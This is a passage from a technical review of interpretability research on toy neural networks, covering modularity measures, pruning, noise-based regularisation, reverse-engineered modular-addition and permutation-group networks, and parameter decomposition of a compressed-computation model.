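Some real disagreement remains. On SCAN, a dataset of text commands that tests whether networks can handle new combinations, Csordás and his co-authors found weights that served only particular combinations, even though the same rules governed the others. This is closer to the non-modular solution Lepori's team was testing for, in which a network learns the combination as a whole. But the odd-one-out networks saw every combination of the two properties during training, so they had less opportunity to fail this way.

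Training a mask means searching a huge number of subnetworks, and the search may find one that does a job in a way the full network never did. Ablation provides better evidence because it tests what the remaining weights can still do.

Even a network with built-in modules may not learn to use a different module for each rule in the data. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from rules such as y = αx₁ + βx₂, where a context variable selects the values of α and β. They gave each network as many modules as there were rules and trained it without specifying which module should handle which rule. The modules often failed to specialise well. In one example, one module was never active and another handled two rules. Assigning one module to each rule by hand improved performance, which suggests that the networks had trouble learning how to divide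 the rules among the modules.

### Pruning

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, used a task that splits into two independent halves. Two outputs are logical functions of inputs 1 and 2, and the other two are logical functions of inputs 3 and 4. All the networks learned the task perfectly. To test whether the networks kept the halves apart, the researchers multiplied the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output and added up the products. If a network keeps the halves apart, paths between them should be much weaker than paths within them. This held for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or three hidden layers the test couldn't establish a difference for both halves.

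They then removed the weakest connections, retrained the network, and repeated this as long as accuracy held up. The paths between the halves became clearly weaker. When several outputs reused an intermediate result, they also had to remove whole neurons first, because wide networks otherwise spread the shared computation over more neurons than it needed.

In a task with pairs of handwritten digits and a separate set of outputs for each digit, 33 of 36 pruned networks consisted of two completely separate modules. The method was less successful when subproblems shared inputs. The structures it found also varied with network depth, and shallow networks merged several stages of a task into one module.

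Patil and colleagues describe pruning as a way to uncover a task's structure, but each round retrains the network, so the final modules may not have existed in the original. This may not matter for testing an interpretability method, because anyone can inspect the pruned network's connections to see whether a path joins its two halves. This check can't be used to determine whether the original dense network was modular.

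### Noise that grows with activity

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, obtained modules without deleting any connections. Their task has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a random nonlinear function of one input. The inputs are independent, so they satisfy the range condition of Dorrell and colleagues. The networks have three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

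During training, the researchers added random noise to each neuron. If a neuron's activity is h, the variance of its noise is σ²|h|^α, where σ sets the overall strength. An outgoing weight w multiplies the noise, so it adds an average squared error of σ²w²|h|^α to the neuron it feeds. The exponent α determines what this error penalises:

- With α = 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity and the error is σ²w². Adding this up over all the weights gives ordinary weight decay.
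- With α = 2, the error is σ²w²h², which is large when an active neuron has large outgoing weights.

Neither weight decay nor noise with α = 0 produced modules. As with the two ways of computing x² + y², weight decay can't favour separate neurons over mixed ones, because rotating the hidden activities leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. When the noise grew with activity (α = 1 or 2), the networks formed four modules. Penalising w²h² without any noise had the same effect.

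To count the modules, Qian and colleagues measured how similar the incoming weights were for each pair of neurons and calculated the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. Each separate cluster of neurons gives one eigenvalue near zero. In the modular networks, four eigenvalues were near zero and the fifth was much larger.

The penalty doesn't work in every network. Linear networks that learned to copy their inputs stayed mixed even with α = 2, and the penalty had less effect in networks whose nonlinearities level off at high inputs. The number of training examples needed to produce modules also grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs, so a toy task with many parts may need far more data than one with four parts.

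Dropout, a standard training technique that randomly switches neurons off, adds noise whose variance grows with the square of the activity, and it also led to modular connections. Someone comparing two toy tasks should therefore keep dropout the same in both. Otherwise, a difference that seems to come from the task may come from dropout.

### Tasks that don't separate

A penalty that can create modules may also create them for a task that doesn't divide cleanly. Qian et al. tested a mild version of this by rotating two of the four variables by 45 degrees, so that each became a mixture of both. The penalty confined the mixing to a single layer in both cases they tried. When they mixed the outputs, the network kept four separate modules until its last layer, where it combined two of them. When they mixed the inputs, the first layer did the mixing and the later layers had four modules.

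In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks on tasks with stronger interactions. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each weight by its size multiplied by the length of its connection. It also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections.

One of their tasks has two outputs, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³. The network split into two parallel modules, one that read x₂ and x₄ and one that read x₁ and x₃. On a regression problem, penalising the size of the weights but not their length gave a sparse network that wasn't modular. The gain in structure came with higher error, by an amount that varied by task. The error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on the task with two outputs, and about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, on another formula.

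Liu and colleagues also used the method on addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 on reaching 59. The wrapping makes the rule inseparable. For the values 0 and 30, the four-point test gives 1 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −59. The trained network contained three parallel parts, which all worked on the same problem instead of corresponding to the two inputs. Removing any one part cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare this arrangement to voting. The parts look like modules in a diagram of the connections, but they don't do different jobs.

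Another of their tasks was to combine two rearrangements of four objects. This rule is also inseparable, since the effect of one rearrangement depends on the other. The network learned to represent each rearrangement with nine active neurons, and the team points out that a 3 × 3 table of numbers can also represent one. But one of the nine neurons recorded whether the rearrangement was even or odd, which isn't an entry in such a table, so the matching count is weaker evidence than it first appears.

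These results can't be compared directly with those for the separable formula, because the penalty was 100 times stronger in the modular addition experiment. Training the same network under the same penalty on x + y and on xy would be a cleaner test.

| | Task with separate subproblems, no added pressure | Same kind of task, with added pressure | Task with more interaction, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
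| Clune and colleagues | Left and right inputs never separate | Inputs separate in 56% of trials | Q higher than without the cost, but lower than on the retina task |
| Patil and colleagues | No clear separation in deeper networks | Two separate modules in 33 of 36 trials | Less success as inputs overlap |
| Qian and colleagues | No modules | Four modules | Four modules, except in the layer that mixes two variables |
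| Liu and colleagues | Not modular when only weight size is penalised | Two parallel modules | Three parallel parts with the same job |

In these experiments, the added pressure largely determined whether a network divided into parts, and the task influenced what the parts did. The exception was the double-addition networks, which used mostly separate weights for each sum without the added pressure.

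### What different measures detect

The double-addition result seems to conflict with the finding that deeper networks didn't separate two unrelated halves of a task, because both tasks have separate inputs and outputs for each half. The experiments used different measures, which may partly explain the conflict. A mask keeps a small set of weights that is enough for one half and ignores the rest. The path score counts every weight, including those whose effects cancel out. A network could therefore look modular under a mask but mixed by the path score.

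Modularity measured from activity can also differ from modularity measured from weights, because two unconnected modules will have correlated activities if their inputs are correlated. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) calculates Q both from the network's weights and from the correlations between its neurons' activities. It also scores separately whether groups of neurons connect to particular inputs or outputs.

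Most of these measures are also based on individual neurons, so they detect no modules when one neuron carries x + y and another carries x − y, even though a rotation would separate the two variables. To handle such cases, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, different computations use different neurons. At the next, a rotation of the activities separates the computations. At the loosest, separating them may take a more general linear transformation, within set limits.

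Saha and her co-authors found that many vision models, language models and recurrent networks that weren't modular at the first level were modular at another. Earlier work had found no modular structure in some of the recurrent networks, which had learned several cognitive tasks. In these networks, they found parts of the activity space where a disruption impaired one task but spared a second, and other parts where it impaired the second but spared the first.

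Looser definitions are also easier to satisfy, so these results would be stronger evidence if compared with results on a task that has no separate parts to find. The results still affect how to interpret a failed test, because a method that examines neurons one at a time could miss modules in such a network that a method that looks for directions could find.

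## Arithmetic and group tasks whose networks have been reverse-engineered

Researchers have worked out in some detail how a few small networks solve tasks whose rules can't be split into a separate function of each input. The most studied is addition modulo a number p, where the wrap-around prevents such a split. The networks still have recognisable parts, but not the ones a person would expect from reading the rule.

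### Addition as rotation

A network can add numbers modulo p by turning them into angles:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding p to a amounts to k full turns, so the circle takes care of the wrapping.
2. It combines the two angles into w(a + b). The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so this step relies on identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Every term multiplies something from a by something from b.
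3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer, they can serve as output weights.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) credits this account to earlier work on a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. With that modulus, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers a score of about 0.998. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the scores. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from one frequency to another.

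A ReLU layer can't multiply directly, but it can produce the products much as the squaring units described earlier do. Suppose a hidden unit receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts called phases, and its weight to answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Its contribution to the score for c contains the term the network needs, cos(w(a+b−c)), along with others that depend on the phases. Averaging over many units with random phases cancels the other terms and leaves the needed one multiplied by 4/(3π²), or about 0.135. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with these weights gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof doesn't establish whether training finds such weights.

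Periodic activations alone aren't evidence of this procedure, because a network could place both inputs on circles without combining them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies a stricter test to a model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. The model's attention layer contained the separate factors, and its feedforward layer contained their products.

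Such a network divides into parts by frequency. Each neuron responds to both inputs at one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency form a group that does the whole task imprecisely. Removing a group makes the combined output of the remaining groups less reliable but doesn't remove a particular input or step from the computation.

The task doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* for networks with squaring units that train on every pair of inputs. In their setting, the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron almost always suppresses the others.

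The number of neurons involved can also vary. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on addition modulo 31. After ordinary training, the first layer's outgoing weights were as concentrated as if they were spread equally over 154 neurons. When the team rescaled the training signal to the same size for every neuron, the figure rose to 254. Both kinds of network used the same Fourier procedure, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with rescaling.

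Outgoing weights may exaggerate the difference. When Sager and colleagues instead removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer's score, the effect was spread over the equivalent of 42% of the layer after ordinary training and 80% with the rescaled signal. The gap is still large, so someone who uses modular addition to test a circuit-finding method can't infer the correct circuit size from the task.

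### Clocks and pizzas

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that transformers learn two procedures for modular addition, depending on their attention. The researchers called these the clock and the pizza. Both start by placing the inputs on a circle but then combine them differently.

In a clock, attention multiplies the cosines and sines and produces the point at angle w(a + b), which lies on the circle. In a pizza, attention simply adds the two points, giving (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb). This equals

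2cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Adding the points that represent inputs a and b on the circle gives a point inside a disc, on a line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum modulo p share a line, and a − b determines how far along it the point falls. Later layers have to identify which line the point is on. If the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, the resulting point is close to the centre and the circle's frequency provides little information.

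Zhong and colleagues associated the clock algorithm with trainable attention and the pizza algorithm with attention that gives both inputs a fixed, equal weight. If they were right, a small change in architecture can change the algorithm a network learns.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, concluded that the two transformers learn the same procedure. They studied both transformers on addition modulo 59, along with two networks without attention. One of these added the learned vectors for a and b before the hidden layer, and the other concatenated them.

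Their theorem assumes that each neuron in the first hidden layer receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), which earlier experiments support as a good approximation. It covers two cases, neither of which produces a clock. If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the neurons at a given frequency together represent the pizza's two-dimensional disc. If the phases vary independently, the neurons represent a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions and records the positions of a and b separately.

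To see which shape the networks had learned, the team grouped the neurons by frequency and measured how many dimensions each group's inputs varied in. In both transformers, and in the network that added its vectors, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, which indicates a disc. One of these three networks was a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the network that kept its vectors side by side, the inputs varied about equally in four dimensions, as the theorem predicts for a torus.

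The team also compared phases across hundreds of trained networks and found almost the same distribution in both transformers. The circle appears in later layers and in the output scores. The disagreement was about the input to the first hidden layer, where the evidence favours the pizza for both types of attention. The study covers only modular addition.

Architecture still mattered, but not in the way Zhong and colleagues had proposed. In the network with the torus, a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs can recover the position of a alone, so a method that finds directions could separate the two numbers at that point. In the networks with the disc, no weighted sum can do this, because only the sum of the two positions remains.

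### Three readings of the permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means applying one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition. Three teams trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer to combine rearrangements in S₅ and reached different conclusions about how the networks work.

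Chughtai and colleagues explain the networks using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two of them reproduces the cosine identity above. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones, and for addition each corresponds to a frequency. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each answer c a score that is highest when c equals the combination of the inputs.

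They supported this with several measurements on one network. The scores for the 120 possible answers could have varied in 120 directions, but two directions predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of their variance. Keeping only those two reduced the test loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. All the networks they trained used representations, but the networks differed in how many they used, which ones, and the order in which these appeared. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training.

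Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They explain the network using subgroups (sets of rearrangements closed under combination) and cosets (shifted copies of a subgroup).

Parity is the simplest example. A rearrangement is even or odd according to how many swaps it takes. Parities combine by exclusive-or, so the combination of two rearrangements is odd only if exactly one of them is odd. One neuron receives +1 if the left rearrangement is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the right one. The total is 0 when the parities match and otherwise 2 or −2. The ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs flipped to detect that case.

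Other neurons work the same way with more than two cosets. Their left and right values cancel when the combination belongs to a particular coset, such as all rearrangements that put object 5 in first position. Together, the 25 facts of the form "object i is in position j" identify the answer.

The team found this pattern in almost all the neurons of 228 networks trained on S₅ and the larger group S₆. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces output scores resembling those in the matrix account, so the scores fit both accounts. To test their own account, they modified the networks. Flipping the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while flipping only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value, which turns the −2 into 2 instead of 0, lowered the loss, an improvement the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

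Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but hadn't explained how the neurons combine. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors. The network has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and the sum over all pairs gives the right answer the highest score.

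This also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn the standard representation of S₅ much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The other one needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by using them to try to prove that the networks were accurate. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that followed it exactly and calculated the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest score for each pair of inputs. They then bounded how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin exceeded that bound, the real network had to be right on that pair. A better explanation gives a proof that covers more pairs and takes less computation.

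They tested this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Checking every input took 2.2 seconds and confirmed that the networks were always right. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The new explanation gave an average lower bound of 50.4%, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. Forty-five of the networks visibly departed from the new explanation, some by lacking neurons for certain pairs. For the other 55, the average lower bound was 91.7%.

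The 0% guarantee is weak evidence against the coset account, because turning an explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues say theirs may have been too pessimistic. The guarantees above 90% strongly support the new account, but only in the networks where they hold.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a negative control, a network that they knew the coset explanation couldn't fit. The results pointed in the same direction, so the original results are weaker evidence for that explanation than they would seem without the control.

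Recent theory supports part of the combined explanation. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, for any finite group, each neuron in their networks with squaring units converges to one irreducible representation and uses it in the simplest possible form, a matrix of rank one. The weights in Wu's account also have this form. But even with a fully known group and a single hidden layer, the best current explanation fits about half of the networks, so anyone using S₅ as a task with a known solution has to check that the explanation fits the particular network.

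### The same task in different architectures

A 2026 forum post compared networks with bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU hidden layers on arithmetic modulo 97. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, so it can form products directly. SwiGLU, which many current language models use, does the same but first passes one of the sums through a smooth nonlinear function. All three networks reached more than 99% accuracy on held-out data.

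For each possible answer, the post's author made a 97 × 97 table of a network's scores for that answer on every pair of inputs. The author then broke each addition table down into frequencies and calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly they were used. The exponential of the entropy is the equivalent number of equally strong frequencies.

| Network | Entropy | Equivalent number of frequencies |
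|---|---|---|
| Exact addition table | 4.57 | 97 |
| Bilinear | 4.33 | 76 |
| SwiGLU | 2.87 | 18 |
| ReLU | 0.37 | 1.4 |

The author describes the bilinear network as clean and the ReLU network as messy. By this measure, though, the ReLU network is the sparsest of the three, and its few strong frequencies are what one would expect from the reverse-engineering studies. Which network counts as orderly depends on whether "orderly" means closely matching the exact table or having few parts. A method that assumes sparse parts might do better on the ReLU network.

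For multiplication, the author looked at rank, roughly the number of independent patterns in a table. About 25 patterns captured 90% of the bilinear network's table. The ReLU network needed more, but the post is inconsistent about how many, giving over 90 in one place and about twice the bilinear figure, or about 50, in another. The SwiGLU network's figure was close to the ReLU network's.

The bilinear network's low rank comes at least partly from its design. Each number entered the networks as a list of 32 values, and a bilinear layer can't turn two such lists into a table with a rank above 32. The exact multiplication table for a nonzero answer has rank 96, so low rank doesn't show that a network learned the rule more faithfully.

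These results are informal. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text that relies on language models. The reported figures come from one random seed, though the author says other seeds gave similar results. The tables record each network's output scores, so they don't show how the computation is divided among its neurons. Still, the comparison suggests that architecture affects which solution a network learns when accuracy is the same.

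### Addition and division in one network

Training one network on two arithmetic tasks might produce modules that correspond to the tasks, even if neither task splits by input. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) used this idea to test a new interpretability method in *The Loss Kernel*. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97 until it was perfectly accurate on both. They gave each task its own input symbols to encourage separate mechanisms.

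The method makes many small random changes to the weights while keeping the overall loss low, and records how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. If two tasks use entirely separate weights and the total loss is a sum of their losses, the covariance between those losses should be zero.

The researchers measured this for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Pairs from the same task often had substantial covariance, while pairs from different tasks had covariance close to zero. A map of the inputs showed one cluster for addition, one for division, and a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

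Separate mechanisms would produce this result, but Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the network well enough to say whether its mechanisms are separate. Yet they later describe the experiment as showing that the method can identify "ground-truth functional separation". In their theory, separate weights imply zero covariance, but the converse doesn't hold, since two tasks can share weights while their losses vary independently.

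The two tasks might also share something, because dividing nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to subtraction. Each nonzero number has a kind of logarithm modulo 96, and dividing two numbers subtracts their logarithms. A network could therefore solve both tasks by combining angles, and might use some of the same neurons for both. Zero has no logarithm, which may be why divisions involving zero formed their own cluster.

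Csordás and colleagues used weight masks and ablation on networks that add and multiply. Applying both to the addition and division network would provide independent evidence. Without such evidence, that network isn't yet a matched task for this interpretability method.

### A network that may not have learned its rule

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published two challenges in which participants had to recover an unknown rule from a trained network. The second used a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. It was trained on only some of the pairs and classified 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

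Two researchers who took up the challenge found that attention contributed little. When they fixed each attention head's weights at their averages, the network gave the same answer as before on 92.9% of inputs. The simplified network worked much like a lookup table. Each number added a stored amount to two totals, and the network answered 1 if both totals passed a threshold. This rule matched 97.9% of the simplified network's answers.

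They tested the explanation on the full network by replacing its internal values with values from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. About 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. They concluded that the network had memorised the training examples in compressed form and answered other inputs based on nearby examples. They thought the original rule couldn't be recovered from the weights because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution with a caveat, agreeing that the argument was strong but calling the failure to recover the rule a limitation.

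If they are right, training didn't put any of the task's structure into the network, and high accuracy on held-out pairs didn't rule this out.

Another researcher, who could compare the network with the actual rule, disagreed with part of this account. The rule divides the grid of number pairs with one straight line and two curves. The researcher argued that the network uses the first number to choose a pattern for a whole row of the grid and the second to estimate where the answer changes. Four of the network's 1,024 hidden neurons were enough to match 98.7% of its answers. The straight line runs where the two inputs add up to about 133. Along it, the inputs' contributions to one of these four neurons also had a roughly constant sum, as they would if the network had partly learned that boundary.

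The same researcher pointed out that if this explanation is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed the replacement test. To check the new explanation, the researcher set the weights of a similar transformer by hand so that it reproduced the rule exactly. This showed that such a mechanism can work, but the researcher acknowledged that the trained network might use a different one.

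## Parameter decomposition and the toy model that lacked the structure it was built to test

One toy model built to test parameter decomposition performed well because of an accident in how its designers set up the task.

### What the methods look for

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced, treats all of a network's weights as one long vector. It searches for component vectors with three properties:

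- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves few layers and has a low rank in each. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.

Treating the whole network as a single component would be faithful and need only one component per input, but that component wouldn't be simple. Treating each neuron as a separate component would be faithful and fairly simple, but explaining one output could take many components.

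The method learns the components by gradient descent and penalizes departures from each property. For minimality, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on each input. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimated effects and trains them to match the original output. The experimenter chooses in advance how many components to keep.

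The model that stores five features in two dimensions has a weight matrix with one column per feature, so each component should keep one column and set the rest to zero. If only the third feature is active, the other four columns multiply zeros and the network doesn't need them. The method found five components that pointed almost exactly along the matrix's columns but were about 11% too short. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can't find these five components, because they return at most two for a matrix with two rows.

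*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced several parts of this procedure. In the original method, each component uses as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on the number of components kept, which nobody would know in advance for a language model. Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

The newer method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. For each piece, a very small network predicts a score g between 0 and 1 for how important that piece is for the current input. Training multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes g towards 0. A piece with g = 1 stays intact. If g = 0, the output has to stay the same when any fraction of the piece is removed, in random combinations with removals from the other pieces.

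Pieces that are always active together belong to one component. In the toy models, the researchers could see these groups without a separate procedure. On the five-feature model, the new method recovered the columns with the right directions and less than 1% error in length.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The five-feature model mostly stores information. For a test that involves more computation, Braun and colleagues gave a network 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and trained it to produce

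yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each one. The network places each input along a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and the network then reads each answer along the direction of the corresponding input. The path that carries the original vector around the neurons is a residual connection, a standard part of language models. It supplies the xᵢ term, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

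A naive solution gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 50. The squared error on an ignored function is x² when x is positive and 0 when it is negative. Between 0 and 1, x² averages 1/3, and x is positive half the time, so the average error is 1/6. Half the functions have this error and the other half have none, so the loss per active input is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 functions alike. It therefore seemed to be computing in superposition, which means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons by sharing neurons among them. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on input sparsity than it should. They called it "compressed computation" because they couldn't settle whether it was superposition.

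Their method found a component for each of the 100 functions. To test these components, they deleted half of them at random. The output barely changed unless the deleted half included the components for the active inputs, in which case the error rose sharply. Some components also helped compute a second function.

Both decomposition methods split the weights leading into this network's neurons into 100 components, one per function, but their results differed for the weights leading out. There, the original method again produced about 100 components, while the newer one produced 50 rank-one pieces that were active together and so amounted to a single component.

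Bushnaq and colleagues attributed the earlier answer to a poor choice of how many components to keep, and their own decomposition matched the network more closely. But they acknowledged that they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. When the penalty on g was too strong, their method also split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function, with a higher error. The toy model was supposed to have a known correct decomposition, but nobody had established one for half of the decomposed weights.

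Even the agreement about the incoming weights is weak evidence. Any matrix that multiplies sparse inputs splits into one column per input, and the network needs only the columns whose inputs are active. This is true regardless of what the neurons compute, so a network with random weights would have the same 100 components.

### Where the low loss came from

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly, so reading out one input picks up a little of the others. The neurons have to correct for this. If M is the matrix of corrections, their real task is to produce

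ReLU(x) + Mx

The entries of M are fixed random numbers, typically about 0.03 in size. To test whether they mattered, the team removed the residual connection, trained a single hidden layer directly on these labels, and varied M. Without M, no network achieved a loss below the naive loss. As the entries of M grew from zero, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose again when they became large. A random symmetric matrix produced almost exactly the same results as the original mixing.

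Braun and colleagues had supposed that the residual connection helped training but wasn't the source of the improvement. To test this, Bhagat's team trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on labels without mixing. The loss immediately rose to the naive level or above. If mixing had only helped the network find a good solution, the network should have kept its advantage after the switch.

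A rough calculation suggests why an extra term in the labels could make the task easier. When one input is active and positive, the correct output is (I + M)x, where I is the identity matrix. A layer of 50 neurons can reproduce I + M along only 50 of its 100 perpendicular directions. Without M, every direction matters equally, so dropping any 50 gives the naive loss. A symmetric M stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the network can keep the stretched ones and drop the shrunken ones, which add less to the loss.

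This reduction in loss grows in proportion to M. The loss that mixing adds grows with the square of M, mainly because negative inputs now require an output of Mx instead of zero. Mixing therefore lowers the total loss only when M is small. For entries of the size in the original model, the calculation gives a loss between 0.06 and 0.07.

The calculation ignores some of the ReLUs' limits, but the trained weights fit it well. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space that M stretches. Bhagat and colleagues also built an untrained network from M alone, and it beat the naive loss, though by less than the trained network did. They hadn't fully worked out how the trained network functioned, but the experiments without mixing are strong evidence that its advantage didn't come from computing ReLUs in superposition.

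### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

Removing the residual connection eliminates the accidental advantage but doesn't make the network share neurons, partly because squared error doesn't reward sharing. Linda and Phil showed this in a July 2026 forum post using a simpler problem, in which a network only has to store features and read them back.

Take three features and two neurons. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1, and the network reads out all three with a weighted sum of the neurons. The loss adds up the errors on the three outputs and averages over which feature is active. There are at least three ways to arrange the features:

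1. **Drop one feature.** Two features get a neuron each and the third gets nothing. The only error is 1, when the third is active. This happens a third of the time, so the loss is 1/3 for squared error and also for fourth-power error.

2. **Share a neuron.** One feature has its own neuron and two share the other. When either of these two is active, the network can't tell which, so its best answer is ½ for both. The squared errors add up to ¼ + ¼ = ½, and this happens two thirds of the time, for a loss of 1/3. The fourth powers add up to 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, for a loss of 1/12.

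3. **Use a triangle.** The features point in three directions 120° apart. If the output for the active feature is s, the outputs for the others are −s/2. The squared error is (1 − s)² + s²/2, and the fourth-power error is (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/8. Both are smallest at s = 2/3, where they equal 1/3 and 1/27.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |
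| Share a neuron | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Triangle | 1/3 | 1/27 |

Squared error is the same for all three, but fourth-power error is much lower for the triangle. A single error of 1 adds as much to the fourth-power error as 16 errors of ½, so spreading the error over many outputs reduces it.

Linda and Phil suspected that the tie under squared error holds for every arrangement that uses all the neurons, but they hadn't checked a proof. With one active feature, the tie follows from a standard least-squares result. For T features and D neurons, the best read-out for any such arrangement makes the whole network a projection onto a D-dimensional space, and the squared errors of that projection add up to T − D. The average loss is therefore (T − D)/T, which is 1/3 here. For 100 features and 50 neurons it is ½, the same loss as dropping half the features.

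In their experiments, networks with two neurons and three to five features behaved accordingly. Squared error produced no consistent pattern and left some features almost on top of one another, while fourth-power error kept the features apart. Linda and Phil also warn that squared error doesn't push against superposition, so a network may keep something like superposition from its random starting weights.

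The pentagon of five features is consistent with this result because, although that model also used squared error, its outputs pass through a ReLU. With the same ReLU, the triangle would have no error, since s could be 1 and both values of −½ would become 0.

### The repaired model

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made both changes to the original model. They removed the residual connection, so the network had only ReLU(x) to compute, and trained it to minimise the fourth power of the error. The network still had 100 inputs, about two active at a time, and 50 neurons.

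Removing the residual connection wasn't enough to make the network compute all 100 functions well. With squared error, it computed half of them well and did not compute the rest. When the loss used the fourth power of the error instead, the network computed all 100 about equally well, and the standard deviation of the error across functions fell from 100% of the average to 3%. Every exponent tried above 2 had the same effect.

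The discredited model had also treated its inputs evenly, so the researchers needed to know how the new network worked. They found that it gives each input a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that respond strongly to that input. Each input has a weight of about +0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 to the others. Each neuron belongs to about a dozen codewords. The outgoing weights are close to a constant times the pseudoinverse of the incoming weights, which is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them.

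Suppose input 7 is active and positive. The neurons in its codeword activate, the ReLU sets the rest to zero, and the outgoing weights turn this pattern into a large value at output 7. Other codewords share some of these neurons, so small errors appear at other outputs. The network limits these errors by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

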